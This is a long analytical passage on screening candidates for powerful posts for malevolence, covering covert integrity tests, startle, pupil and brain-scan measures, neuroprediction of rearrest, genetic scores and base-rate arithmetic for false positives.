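Some police forces avoid this problem by not telling officers when they are being tested. In a covert integrity test, investigators stage a chance to steal, lie or take a bribe and record what the officer does.

Suppose several drivers have accused an officer of taking cash from their cars. Investigators leave $300 in marked notes in a parked car with a hidden camera, and have a dispatcher send the officer to deal with the car as an abandoned vehicle. They decide beforehand what counts as passing, such as recording the full amount and handing it in. The officer fails by pocketing any of the money. If another officer arrives first or the paperwork goes missing, the result is inconclusive.

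An integrity test can target someone already under suspicion, or it can be random and involve anyone on duty. In New York in 1973, investigators arranged for about 50 police officers to receive "lost" wallets containing cash, and about three in ten kept the money. The city expanded its testing after the Mollen Commission, an inquiry into police corruption, reported in 1994. Random tests since then have caught few officers, while targeted tests catch a larger share, as one would expect. Failure rates are hard to compare between forces because they depend on how tempting the scenario is and whether careless paperwork counts as a failure.

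These tests are hard to game because the officer does not know which wallet is the test. Unlike conditional reasoning tests, they can still work when people know about them, since the only safe response is to hand in every wallet. Clare Diane Harris knew of almost no high-security job that used hard-to-fake measures of malevolence, but named well-designed behavioural tests as a possible exception.

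However, an officer who hands in every wallet for fear of a test may be no more honest than before. The programme then prevents theft without revealing the officer's character. That is a good result for a police force, but it is much less useful to someone deciding whether to give a person power that nobody will be able to check.

Critics object that the tests are entrapment, which in US criminal law means that officials induced someone to commit a crime that the person was not already disposed to commit. Leaving money in a car gives an officer the kind of opportunity that police work often brings. Having an undercover colleague plead for a week for help with a sick child's medical bills would be very different, and failing that test would be weaker evidence of how the officer usually behaves. Staged temptations can also damage trust among colleagues who have done nothing wrong. Prenzler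 and Ronken (2001) surveyed Australian police departments and found general opposition to random tests but more support for targeted ones.

Cost is another objection. Investigators may need a vehicle, actors, cameras and several days of work to observe a single decision.

### Staging a temptation for a chief executive

A company choosing a chief executive could adapt the method. During recruitment, a courier might deliver a competitor's confidential prices to the candidate "by mistake". An actor playing a junior employee might offer to take the blame for an error the candidate had made. To look for cruelty as well as dishonesty, the testers could give the candidate an easy chance to humiliate the employee in front of others. They would record whether the candidate returned the prices, took responsibility for the error and treated the employee decently.

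Failing several such tests would be useful evidence, but passing one would mean little, because an entirely selfish person may also have good reason to behave well. Suppose a dishonest candidate could keep $500 in cash but expects the new job to bring in $10 million. Stealing would pay only if the chance of losing the job as a result were below 500 / 10,000,000, or one in 20,000, so a patient psychopath would hand the money in. Once in charge, the same person might be able to steal $50 million with little risk of discovery, and would then have good reason to do it.

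Power also changes the situation in ways that a small test, such as whether a candidate returns a wallet, cannot reproduce. Leaders often act through committees and subordinates. Jeon and Mago describe experiments on group decisions, involving more than 10,000 people, in which harm roughly tripled when responsibility was shared and fell when people had to justify their choices to the group. Leaders also face rivals whom they may fear, and in the first-strike games fear readily led ordinary people to attack.

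A board could reduce the role of chance by staging several different situations over a year, and could continue the tests after the appointment to discourage misconduct. The testers would then have to stay independent of the person they were testing, because a chief executive who controls the security department's budget could find out about the tests or cancel them, and a head of state could dismiss the people who run them.

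## Brain scans and bodily responses

A patient candidate can pass a staged temptation by deciding to behave well. Brain and body measures target reactions that people do not choose, such as the strength of a blink. Althaus and Baumann thought such measures might be particularly hard to manipulate, though probably only after much more research. They suggested looking for signs of pleasure, or a lack of distress, in the brains of people watching others in pain.

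### What the instruments record

- Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in the brain. Active regions draw in more oxygen-rich blood, so a scanner can locate activity to within a few millimetres, but the blood takes several seconds to respond. A machine costs roughly $300,000 to $3 million.
- Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It can time a response to within milliseconds but locates it poorly.
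- A startle test uses small electrodes below the eye to record how strongly the eyelid muscle contracts after a sudden noise.
- Pupillometry uses a camera to measure the pupils, which widen when a person sees something emotional.

The main reasons to hope that people cannot fake these measures are that a startle blink begins within about a twentieth of a second, too fast for a decision, and that few people know what their brain activity should look like. Clare Diane Harris is less hopeful about heart rate and sweating, which polygraphs record, because people can change them by breathing fast or through training.

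### The startle test

*Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content* describes a typical startle test, which the researchers used to study reactions to news photographs of the Boston Marathon bombings. The participant puts on headphones and looks at a picture for six seconds. Three to five seconds in, the headphones play a twentieth-of-a-second burst of white noise at about 95 decibels, and the electrodes record the blink. The next picture appears after a pause of 10 to 16 seconds. A few pictures come without noise so that the participant cannot predict the noise.

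The examiner then compares the average strength of the blinks during unpleasant pictures with the average during neutral ones. Most people blink harder during unpleasant pictures, probably because fear prepares the body to defend itself. In *Effects of Picture Size Reduction and Blurring on Emotional Engagement*, pictures of threats and mutilation produced the strongest blinks, and pictures of erotic couples the weakest. If someone's blinks average 50 units during neutral pictures and 60 during unpleasant ones, researchers call the difference of 10 startle potentiation.

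In a classic 1993 study of psychopathy, Christopher Patrick, Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang tested 54 imprisoned sex offenders, whom they had divided into psychopathic, mixed and non-psychopathic groups using interviews and files. In the mixed and non-psychopathic groups, startle blinks grew stronger from pleasant to neutral to unpleasant pictures. The psychopathic group lacked this pattern, which *Do EEG and Startle Reflex Modulation Vary with Self-Reported Aggression* cites as a sign that its members process emotional material abnormally.

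The difference in blinks was related to the emotional side of psychopathy and not to antisocial behaviour, so screening with this test might detect callous people who have never broken the law. The groups also described their feelings about the pictures similarly, so the blinks revealed a difference that a questionnaire would have missed. But the groups did not differ in other bodily responses, which supports Larsen's point that such measures often fail to show shallow emotions in psychopaths.

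*Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* (Buckels, Williams and colleagues, 2023) later found related patterns outside prison, in two studies of ordinary people. In both studies, people with stronger sadistic tendencies had weaker blinks on average across all types of picture. In the second, all four dark traits were linked to weaker blinks, and people higher in psychopathy and sadism also showed less startle potentiation.

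Pupil responses show a similar pattern. In *Emotional Modulation of the Pupil Response in Psychopathy*, Burley, Gray and Snowden (2018) tested 82 male offenders with mental disorders. Those who scored high on factor 1 of the PCL-R, which covers manipulation and callousness, had weaker pupil responses to unpleasant images and angry faces, but not to pleasant material.

Weak responses can also have other causes. *Facial Expression Recognition, Fear Conditioning, and Startle Modulation in Female Subjects* reports that girls with conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent rule-breaking and aggression in young people, blinked less strongly at every type of picture. *Physiological reactivity at rest and in response to social or emotional stimuli*, a review of brain injury research, describes two studies in which injured people blinked less strongly than others during unpleasant pictures. Work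 experience can matter too. Cheng and colleagues (2007) found that doctors who practised acupuncture lacked the usual brain response to seeing needles enter someone's skin. A test for lack of distress might therefore flag a surgeon or a former soldier who is not callous.

### Why a group difference does not identify a person

Suppose startle potentiation averages 20 units among non-psychopaths and 15 among psychopaths, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. The gap is half a standard deviation. With 200 people in each group, this gap would be five times its standard error, so a researcher could be confident that the two populations' averages differ.

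If the two groups' scores are drawn as bell curves, the peaks are close together and the curves overlap almost everywhere. An examiner who flags everyone below 17.5, halfway between the averages, will flag 60% of the psychopaths but also 40% of the others. To flag only 5% of the others, the examiner must lower the cut-off to about 3.5, and will then flag only 13% of the psychopaths.

The table shows how far apart the two groups' averages would have to be for a much better test, if both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

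| Gap between the averages, in standard deviations | AUC | Psychopaths caught when the test flags 5% of others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 20% |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 64% |

Testing more people makes researchers more certain that the averages differ, but it does not reduce the overlap between psychopaths' results and other people's. A study can therefore be right about psychopaths as a group and still provide a poor test of an individual leader.

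### Predicting rearrest

The best-known attempt to predict what individuals will do from brain scans is *Neuroprediction of future rearrest* (Aharoni, Vincent and colleagues, 2013), which used a mobile scanner to test 96 men shortly before their release from two New Mexico prisons.

The men watched letters flash on a screen for a quarter of a second each. They had to press a button as fast as possible for every X but not for a K. Since 84% of the letters were X's, the men got into the habit of pressing and wrongly pressed for about a quarter of the K's. The researchers compared brain activity during these mistakes with activity during correct presses in one small region of the anterior cingulate cortex, a part of the brain involved in noticing errors and controlling impulses. They had chosen the exact spot from scans of 102 non-offenders.

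Aharoni and colleagues then followed the men for up to four years. The odds of rearrest were about twice as high for men with low activity as for men with high activity, after adjusting for age, PCL-R scores, drug and alcohol problems and mistakes on the task.

Poldrack (2013), in *How well can we predict future criminal acts from fMRI data?*, reanalysed the data that Aharoni and colleagues had published. Among the half of the men with lower activity, 60% were rearrested, compared with 46% of the other half. Predicting that only the lower-activity half would be rearrested would have been right for about 57% of the men, compared with about 53% for predicting that all of them would be.

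Poldrack's main objection was that a model usually fits the people used to build it better than it fits anyone else. He therefore built the model on nine-tenths of the men, predicted the outcomes of the remaining tenth, and repeated this until he had predicted every man's outcome. He scored each prediction by squaring the gap between the predicted chance of rearrest and what happened (1 for rearrest, 0 for none). If a man given a 70% chance of rearrest was rearrested, for example, the error was 0.3², or 0.09. Adding brain data reduced the average error from 0.214 to 0.207, or by about 3%. Poldrack called the added predictive power exceedingly small.

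In *Predictive accuracy in the neuroprediction of rearrest*, Aharoni, Mallett and colleagues (2014) responded with their own analysis of accuracy and reached a more favourable conclusion. Poldrack replied that they still had not tested the model on people whose data had not been used to build it. Even in the original paper, Aharoni and colleagues doubted that brain measures alone could ever outperform existing risk assessments, but they thought the measures might improve those assessments, perhaps more for treatment decisions than for sentencing.

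Steele, Claus and colleagues (2015), in *Multimodal imaging measures predict rearrest*, combined fMRI and EEG data from 45 of the same men and reported a more impressive figure, 83% accuracy. They tested each man with a model built on the others. But with so few men, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 91%. The researchers also tried several models and ways of measuring the EEG signal, and 83% was the best result.

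The EEG findings are also hard to reconcile with other research. In this sample, rearrested men had a larger late brain response to their own mistakes. According to *Neurocognitive predictors of treatment completion and daytime activities at follow-up*, two earlier studies found that offenders had a smaller late response than healthy people, and another found a difference only in the early response. A screener therefore would not know which response to look for.

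The most informative follow-up, Allen's *The Neuroprediction of Recidivism* (2021), tested the model on a larger group from the same prisons, made up of 290 men and 248 women. Among the men, activity in the anterior cingulate did not significantly predict rearrest within four years for violent crimes, non-violent crimes or both together, though it was marginally linked to violent rearrest over a longer period. Among the women, activity did predict rearrest for non-violent crimes, but in the opposite direction, so the original rule would have flagged the half less likely to be rearrested for those crimes. *Hemodynamic activity in the limbic system predicts reoffending in women* (Allen, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) later reported the result for women.

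Adding the brain measure for the women raised the AUC from 0.681 to 0.695. Earlier in the dissertation, Allen added two brain measures for 91 of the original men, which raised the AUC from 0.682 to 0.748. The second measure may explain part of the larger gain among the men, but one would also expect a smaller gain when a model is tested on new people.

*Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* (2026) presents more encouraging evidence. It puts the accuracy of ordinary risk assessments at 65–75% and cites studies in which biological measures raised accuracy to as much as 82%. However, several studies in this field are very small, and percentages from different groups are hard to compare because the groups' rearrest rates differ.

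This research also concerns a different kind of person. The task measures impulse control, and factor 1 scores did not predict rearrest in the original study. Someone who spent ten years planning to seize power might have good impulse control and a highly active anterior cingulate.

### Why findings about the brain often shrink

Many reviews describe the psychopathic brain as visibly abnormal. *Neurobiological Correlates in Forensic Assessment*, for example, cites a finding that the temporal lobe was 20% smaller in aggressive psychopaths, along with differences in other regions. Pooled studies of brain activity are less consistent. *A view behind the mask of sanity* (Poeppl, Donges and colleagues, 2019) pooled 28 fMRI studies and found lower activity among psychopaths in the amygdala, which helps process threats, and in parts of the prefrontal cortex, including its upper middle part. *Functional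 neural correlates of psychopathy* (Deming and Koenigs, 2020) found higher activity in the amygdala region and the upper middle prefrontal cortex. The two analyses included different studies and tasks, so both may be correct for the studies they included, but a screener could not use either result as a general sign of psychopathy.

Pooled analyses of this kind usually check whether the locations that studies report cluster together more than expected by chance. A study that finds no difference has no location to report, so it contributes little. In *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021) examined a similar problem in reviews of brain structure by comparing them with the original studies of people assessed with the PCL-R. The reviews mentioned a much smaller share of the null results than of the positive ones. Reviews that recommended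 using the findings in court or in treatment were no more accurate than purely theoretical ones. Larsen, who also wrote *Psychopathy Unmasked*, was a co-author. The analysis suggests that the differences are less consistent than the reviews imply, though it does not prove that psychopaths' brains are normal.

Small samples also exaggerate effects. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek et al., 2022) used scans of about 50,000 people to study links between brain measures and traits such as cognitive ability. The typical correlation was about 0.01, and the largest that replicated was 0.16. The typical study in the field had about 25 participants.

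Suppose a brain measure has a true correlation of 0.10 with callousness. A study of 25 people could easily find a correlation anywhere from −0.31 to 0.48 by chance, but the result would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance only if the correlation were about 0.40 or larger in either direction. If journals mostly publish significant results, most of the correlations readers see will be at least four times too large, and some will be in the wrong direction. A study would need nearly 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the true correlation.

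Marek and colleagues mostly studied ordinary variation in the general population. People with extreme psychopathy may differ more from others, so a study of them might need fewer participants. Researchers would still have to show this by repeating the result in new samples.

Repeated scans of the same person can also give different results. Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020) pooled 90 experiments that had scanned people more than once as they did a task, and found an average reliability of about 0.40. This is another case of the reliability paradox, since such scans are still very good for finding which brain structures a task involves across a group, according to Ahmad Hariri, who led the work (Duke Today, 2020).

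### How a candidate could game the measures

Attention can change a startle result. Newman and colleagues (2010) warned 125 prisoners of possible electric shocks and measured their blinks. Prisoners high in psychopathy showed an unusually weak fear response when they had to concentrate on something else, but a normal one when they had to concentrate on the threat. A coached candidate might therefore pass by paying close attention to the unpleasant parts of each picture. People can also adjust the emotion itself. Volunteers blinked more strongly when Jackson and colleagues (2000) asked them to increase their reactions to unpleasant pictures, and more weakly when asked to suppress them.

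Pupils widen when people do difficult mental arithmetic, so a candidate could multiply two-digit numbers during the unpleasant pictures and rest during the neutral ones. The examiner might mistake the wider pupils for a sign of distress.

People can also manipulate brain scans. Ganis and colleagues (2011) used fMRI to detect which volunteers were hiding information, and identified them all when they cooperated. When the volunteers secretly moved a finger or toe at chosen moments, accuracy fell to 33%. Larger movements can ruin a scan, which is why Aharoni and colleagues used padding to restrain the men's heads. An examiner would notice a candidate who kept moving, but could not easily tell whether the cause was deceit, discomfort or fear of enclosed spaces.

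A candidate could undermine the letter task by responding slowly and carefully, because the measure relies on mistakes. The prisoners each saw about 79 K's and wrongly pressed for about 20 of them. A candidate who made only two or three mistakes would leave the examiner with almost nothing to analyse.

Medication can distort the results even when a candidate doesn't intend to deceive. Diazepam, a common sedative, reduces the effect of unpleasant pictures on the blink, so an anxious candidate who took it might look callous. Opioids narrow the pupils. An examiner could test for drugs and ask candidates to stop taking them, but stopping a prescribed medicine may be unsafe.

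Gaming these tests takes more knowledge than giving flattering answers on a questionnaire, and an unprepared candidate would probably fail. But if a test became a condition of high office, candidates would soon be able to hire coaches with their own equipment. A candidate who could watch their blinks on a screen for a month would have a much better chance of learning to control them.

### The people nobody has scanned

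To build a brain test for malevolence, researchers need scans of people already known to be malevolent. *Neuroprediction and A.I. in Forensic Psychiatry and Criminal Justice* notes that research has concentrated on people with psychopathy or antisocial personality disorder, because these conditions are most closely linked to reoffending. Researchers often use the PCL-R to identify these people, so a brain test that perfectly matched PCL-R scores would also reproduce their errors.

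Althaus and Baumann note that researchers would also have to correct for the difference between diagnosed psychopaths and dangerous people who are never diagnosed. No one has assembled the group of undetected malevolent leaders needed to work out that correction, and finding them would require the test that researchers are trying to build.

Prisoners also differ from politicians in ways unrelated to malevolence. In the study by Steele and colleagues, 62% of the men met the criteria for cocaine dependence and 51% for alcohol dependence. In the study by Allen and colleagues, 95% of the women had a history of drug problems. A program trained to distinguish prisoners from other people might learn to recognise the effects of drugs, and would then miss a malevolent leader who doesn't misuse them.

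Researchers could instead scan several thousand junior officials and follow their careers. That would avoid using prisoners, but the results would take decades. If 5,000 people took part and 1% went on to seriously abuse their power, the researchers would have only 50 cases, and they would miss any abuse that stayed hidden.

### Genetic scores

Nobody can fake their own DNA. Althaus and Baumann estimate that genetic differences account for roughly 30–50% of the variation in adult personality. A polygenic score is meant to capture some of this genetic influence by adding up the tiny effects of many common DNA variants.

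So far, such scores are far too weak for screening individuals. Tielbeek and colleagues (2022) combined genetic data from 85,359 people in a study of antisocial behaviour and found a clear link with variants in only one gene. Scores built from the full results were associated with criminal convictions and conduct disorder in other samples, but such associations across groups give little information about an individual. If a score accounted for 2% of the variation in callousness (a correlation of about 0.14), someone two standard deviations above average on the score would be expected to be only 0.28 standard deviations above average in callousness.

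The genetic influences on antisocial behaviour also overlapped heavily with those on depression (a genetic correlation of 0.63), so a genetic screen would tend to penalise people with a family history of depression. Clare Diane Harris rejects both polygenic scores and scans that show only brain structure for screening adults, because she expects too few of the people they flag to be malevolent. McAuliffe objects that genetic scores don't rely on any evidence that a person has done anything concerning.

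### The case for combining weak measures

Clare Diane Harris proposes combining measures whose errors are unrelated, so that one can make up for another's mistakes. She takes epilepsy as her model, since EEG and fMRI together appear much more useful for diagnosing it than either alone. For malevolence, she suggests investigating startle and pupil responses, EEG and fMRI, and using whichever prove informative alongside background checks and covert tests of behaviour. She also points out that would-be pilots typically have to take an EEG to screen for epilepsy, so requiring a brain measure for a responsible job would not be new.

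If measures are equally good and their errors are independent, the combined gap between psychopaths and other people grows with the square root of the number of measures. Sixteen measures with a gap of 0.5 standard deviations each would produce a combined gap of 2, enough to catch 64% of psychopaths while flagging 5% of others. But finding 16 independent measures of the body and brain is probably impossible, because a sedative, a head injury or a sleepless night could affect a person's blinks, pupils and brain activity at once.

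Measures from entirely different sources are more likely to have independent errors. A sedative may weaken a candidate's startle blink, but it cannot change what former colleagues saw ten years ago. Adding a startle test to colleagues' reports might therefore help more than adding an EEG to a startle test, provided the startle result predicts something about the candidate's conduct that the colleagues have not described.

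## Why a good test still flags mostly innocent people

Suppose researchers solve the problems of faking and noise and produce a test for malevolence with 90% sensitivity and specificity. No existing measure comes close to this for people who have a reason to lie. But if malevolence is rare among the people tested, most of those it flags still won't have the trait.

### Counting the people who fail

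At a base rate of 1%, 10 of 1,000 candidates for powerful posts would be malevolent. The test would flag 9 of them, but also 10% of the other 990, which is 99 people. Only 9 of the 108 people flagged would be malevolent, so the positive predictive value is about 8%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any base rate:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

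The numerator is the share of all candidates whom the test flags correctly, and the denominator is the share it flags, correctly or not. The fraction here is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or 0.083.

If the base rate were 10%, the test would flag 90 of the 100 malevolent candidates and 90 of the 900 others, for a predictive value of 50%. To reach 50% at the 1% base rate, the test would need a specificity of about 99.1%, wrongly flagging only 9 of the 990 innocent candidates.

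Even experts often get this wrong. In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School how likely it is that someone who tests positive has a disease, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The answer is about 2%, but only 11 of the 60 gave it, and nearly half said 95%. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* describes a similar mistake in personality judgments, even though the participants had estimated the base rates themselves.

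Psychologists have known about the problem since at least the 1950s. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. They added that researchers "virtually never" reported base rates, so readers could not tell whether most tests met this standard. The imaginary test fails this standard because it is right about only 900 of the 1,000 candidates (9 malevolent people flagged and 891 others cleared), while clearing everyone without testing would be right about 990.

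### Requiring people to fail two tests

One remedy is to reject only people who fail two different tests. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, then among the 108 people who failed the first test, it flags 90% of the 9 malevolent ones (8.1 on average) and 10% of the 99 others (9.9). Malevolent people then make up 45% of those rejected, up from 8%, but an average of 1.9 malevolent people get through instead of 1.

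Only people who fail the first test need to take the second, so the second can be slow and expensive. A board could give all 1,000 candidates a one-hour test, then spend a month investigating each of the 108 who failed.

The gain is smaller if the two tests' errors are correlated, as they probably are for different bodily measures. If the correlation is r, the chance that an innocent person fails both tests is 0.01 + 0.09r, and the chance that a malevolent person does is 0.81 + 0.09r. The table shows the results for the 1,000 candidates.

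| Correlation between errors | Malevolent people who fail both | Others who fail both | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 18.8 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 8.4 | 36.6 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 8.6 | 54.5 | 14% |
| 1 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

If the errors of the two tests have a correlation of 0.1, nearly twice as many innocent people fail both as would if the errors were independent. The errors of two questionnaires would probably be more strongly correlated than that.

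### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a well-known example of the same arithmetic. The council was reviewing whether the polygraph, or lie detector, could screen staff at Department of Energy laboratories for spies. Its example has 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and a test with an AUC of 0.90, which is better than the research suggests a polygraph can achieve.

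| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Set to protect loyal staff | 2 | 39 | 8 | 5% |

With the second setting, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. A test can therefore be very accurate overall and still be nearly useless if what it is meant to detect is rare enough.

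The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening employees. It noted that doctors sometimes use an imperfect test on a low-risk population, but they usually have a more accurate one for people who test positive. The polygraph has no such follow-up test. If agencies used it at all, the committee wrote, a failed test should lead to a detailed investigation and not directly to any action against the employee. The committee saw good theoretical reasons to combine the polygraph with other methods but found no serious studies of doing so.

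The committee did think that polygraphs could still be useful for deterring spies or prompting confessions, because people believe they work. A test for malevolence might similarly deter some malevolent people from applying, but only until they learned how often people like them passed.

### Predictive values in practice

Psychiatric hospitals, prisons and courts already use tools that predict who will commit violence or other crimes. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined studies of nine common tools, including the PCL-R. The studies covered 24,847 people in 13 countries, and 5,879 of them offended during an average follow-up of about four years.

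When a violence tool rated people as moderate or high risk, a median of 41% went on to commit violence. The figure was 23% for tools that predict sexual offences and 52% for those that predict any offence. (These are the middle values across samples. The researchers did not pool the predictive values because base rates varied so much.)

Even the 41% predictive value depended on a high base rate. In the typical sample for violence tools, 32% of people became violent. The tools had a sensitivity of 92% but a specificity of only 36%, so they also flagged nearly two thirds of the people who did not become violent. In a group of 1,000 people where only 10 became violent, equally accurate tools would flag about 9 of those 10 and 634 of the other 990. Only about 1.4% of the people flagged would become violent.

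The tools were better at identifying people who were unlikely to offend. Of the people violence tools rated as low risk, 91% did not become violent. Fazel and colleagues suggested using the tools to identify low-risk people, and opposed basing detention or release on the tools alone.

Newer research has not produced a clear improvement. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of people who had left secure psychiatric hospitals. The pooled AUCs for violence ranged from 0.64 to 0.72, depending on the tool. Only nine studies reported sensitivity, specificity or predictive values. Among those that reported positive predictive values for violent reoffending, the values ranged from 30% to 74%. Ogonah and colleagues judged 49 of the 50 studies to have a high risk of bias, mostly because of poor statistical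 analysis.

Poor reporting is common elsewhere too. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, a 2022 review also led by Fazel, covered 36 studies with 597,665 people and found that the tools' performance ranged from poor to moderate. Most of the studies did not report rates of false positives and false negatives. For *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk*, Singh, Fazel and colleagues had to ask other researchers how many of the people labelled high-risk in their studies became violent. Nearly 60 years after Meehl and Rosen's complaint, many studies still left out this figure, which is needed to judge whether a tool is worth using.

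### When an 8% chance is enough

Someone can accept this arithmetic and still favour rejecting everyone who fails the test. A court must be nearly certain before it imprisons someone, but a board choosing a chief executive does not have to prove anything about the candidates. It only has to decide whether an appointment is worth the risk. Meehl and Rosen's standard counts every wrong decision equally, but turning away a good candidate is usually much less harmful than appointing a tyrant.

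Let C be the cost of losing a good candidate, H the harm that a malevolent one would do in the post, and p the chance that this candidate is malevolent. Appointing the candidate has an expected cost of p × H. Rejecting the candidate has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, since the board loses something only if the candidate was good. Rejection is better when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H)

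If H is 100 times C, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. A flagged candidate has an 8% chance of being malevolent, which is far above the threshold. Rejecting all 108 flagged candidates would turn away 99 good people, a loss of 99C, while appointing them all would put nine malevolent people in power, a loss of 900C.

C may also be fairly small. If the second-best candidate is nearly as good as the best, the board loses only the difference between them. The rejected person loses an opportunity but keeps their freedom, unlike a detained patient. Althaus and Baumann point out that society already accepts investigations for top-secret clearances that would be intolerable for a routine job, because more is at stake. Fazel and colleagues similarly argue that a low predictive value for violence may matter less when other people's safety is at risk. But they also argue that a tool needs to be more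 accurate than an ordinary medical test if it can deprive people of their liberty.

Someone has to run the country or the company, but this threshold can rule out every candidate. With a 1% base rate, an untested candidate has a 1% chance of being malevolent, which is just above the threshold of 1/101, so the rule would reject every untested candidate. If H were 1,000 times C, it would also reject everyone who passed, since one of the 892 people the test clears is malevolent.

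The rule works better for comparing candidates. Choosing a candidate who passed the test instead of one who failed lowers the chance of malevolence from 8.3% to 0.1%. If H is 100 times C, this reduces the expected harm by about 8C, while the board loses at most C if the one who failed was the better choice. The case for screening is therefore strongest when there are several good candidates. It is weaker for a founder whose company would collapse without them, or for a politician whose supporters would accept no substitute.

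### How much harm, and who decides?

The defence depends on H, which nobody can measure well. At a 1% base rate, the test changes the decision only if H is between 11 and 891 times C. Below that range, the board should appoint even people who fail the test, and above it the rule rejects even people who pass.

H is also an average over all the malevolent people who might get the post, most of whom would probably cause no catastrophe. Suppose the worst outcome is 10,000 times as bad as losing a good candidate. If one malevolent leader in 100 would cause it, this adds 100C to H, and the board should reject people who fail the test. If only one in 1,000 would, it adds 10C, and the board should appoint them unless smaller harms make up the difference. No one can tell from data which rate is right. Courts, elections and a free press reduce H, so the same test result could justify rejecting someone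 in one country but not in another.

This gives a lot of influence to whoever chooses H. An official who wanted to exclude a rival could argue that the harm would be enormous, and with a large enough H, even a tiny suspicion would be enough to exclude them. Requiring the board to publish its estimate of H before it sees any results would make this harder, as would applying the same estimate to every candidate for the post.

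### The good people who are lost

The test's errors may be related to ability. If it flagged 99 of the 990 good candidates at random, the remaining 891 would be about as able as the original group. But in the 2010 study of managers by Babiak and colleagues, people with higher PCL-R scores got better ratings for communication and strategic thinking. A test that mistook boldness for callousness might therefore reject some of the best candidates.

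The test would also deter some good candidates from applying. The National Research Council warned that security agencies could lose highly skilled people both through false positives and through fear of being wrongly flagged. If a fifth of the 990 good candidates withdrew to avoid the test, the pool would lose 198 people, twice as many as the test wrongly flags.

### Rejecting people who are unusual

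A test's overall specificity can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 100 of the 990 innocent candidates have an unusual way of speaking or showing emotion, and that the test wrongly flags 30 of them and 69 of the other 890. The overall specificity is still 90%, but the test is about four times as likely to wrongly flag an innocent person in the unusual group as one outside it.

There is some evidence that tests can wrongly flag people in some groups more often than in others. According to the National Research Council, honest members of stigmatised groups may show bodily responses during a polygraph test that resemble those of liars. Althaus and Baumann note that autistic people tend to have less of certain forms of empathy but are no more malevolent than the average person. A test that treated low empathy as malevolence would flag many of them.

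Repeated testing makes false positives more harmful. Someone whom the test wrongly flags because of how they speak or react would fail at every company that uses it, and might never get a senior post. If the errors were random, that person would probably pass another company's test. Excluding people this way raises questions of fairness and law that weighing harms against benefits cannot settle.

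Rejecting unusual people could also harm institutions. Someone who annoys colleagues by refusing to go along with them may be the person who objects when a leader proposes something terrible. Althaus and Baumann warn that a regime might use genetic selection to breed out rebellion and independence by calling them "antisocial tendencies". A regime could misuse a personality test in much the same way.

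### False assurance about people who pass

A candidate who passes could cite the result to voters or shareholders as evidence of good character. The National Research Council feared that overconfidence in the polygraph would lead agencies to relax other security measures. If boards relaxed their other safeguards after a malevolence test, screening could increase total harm.

In the example, the test removes nine of the ten malevolent candidates. If all ten would have done equal harm, screening does more harm than good only if weaker oversight lets the remaining one do more than ten times as much damage as they would have without screening. That may be unlikely. But if the test catches only three of the ten, the remaining seven need to do only about 1.4 times as much damage each, which is much easier to imagine if a board stops auditing its chief executive.

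A high pass rate among innocent people also makes the test look better than it is. Passing lowers the chance that a candidate is malevolent from 1% to about 0.1%. A board could correctly announce that "99.9% of the people we clear are safe", but 99% of all candidates are safe.

### The unknown base rate

The base rate used so far was invented. The true rate among people competing for great power is unknown, and the available figures for psychopathy lead to very different conclusions. The table applies the same test, with 90% sensitivity and specificity, to several of these figures.

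| Base rate | Source of the figure | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Invented, for a very rare and extreme form of malevolence | 0.9% |
| 1.2% | General population, in studies that used the PCL-R | 10% |
| 3.9% | The 203 managers in the 2010 study | 27% |
| 12.9% | Certain professional groups, including managers | 57% |

None of these figures comes from contenders for national office or from the heads of AI companies. The base rate also depends on how severe the trait must be to count. Althaus and Baumann have in mind people who would enjoy watching torture or would kill former friends to secure their power. If a government wanted to find only these extreme cases, the base rate might be below 0.1%.

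The rate of malevolence among leaders also depends on how they gain power. Althaus and Baumann point out that leaders chosen by lottery or by birth would be as likely to be malevolent as anyone else. Fierce competition may raise the rate, while good selection procedures may lower it.

Researchers cannot reliably estimate the base rate of malevolence from the share of candidates who fail. If 10.8% fail and the specificity is exactly 90%, the base rate must be 1%. If the specificity is really 91%, the same result implies a base rate of 2.2%. If it is 89%, we would expect more failures than that even in a group with no malevolent people. An error of one percentage point in the specificity can therefore change the estimate by more than the base rate itself.

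### No sample of people who abused extreme power

Fazel and colleagues could calculate the sensitivity of violence tools because thousands of the people in their studies had offended. Nobody can do this for a test that predicts who would misuse control of a state or a very powerful AI system. Few people have ever held such power, and the dictators who abused it most are dead or would refuse the test.

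Even a perfect historical sample would be too small to measure the test's sensitivity precisely. If ten tyrants had taken the test in their youth and nine had been flagged, the observed sensitivity would be 90%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%.

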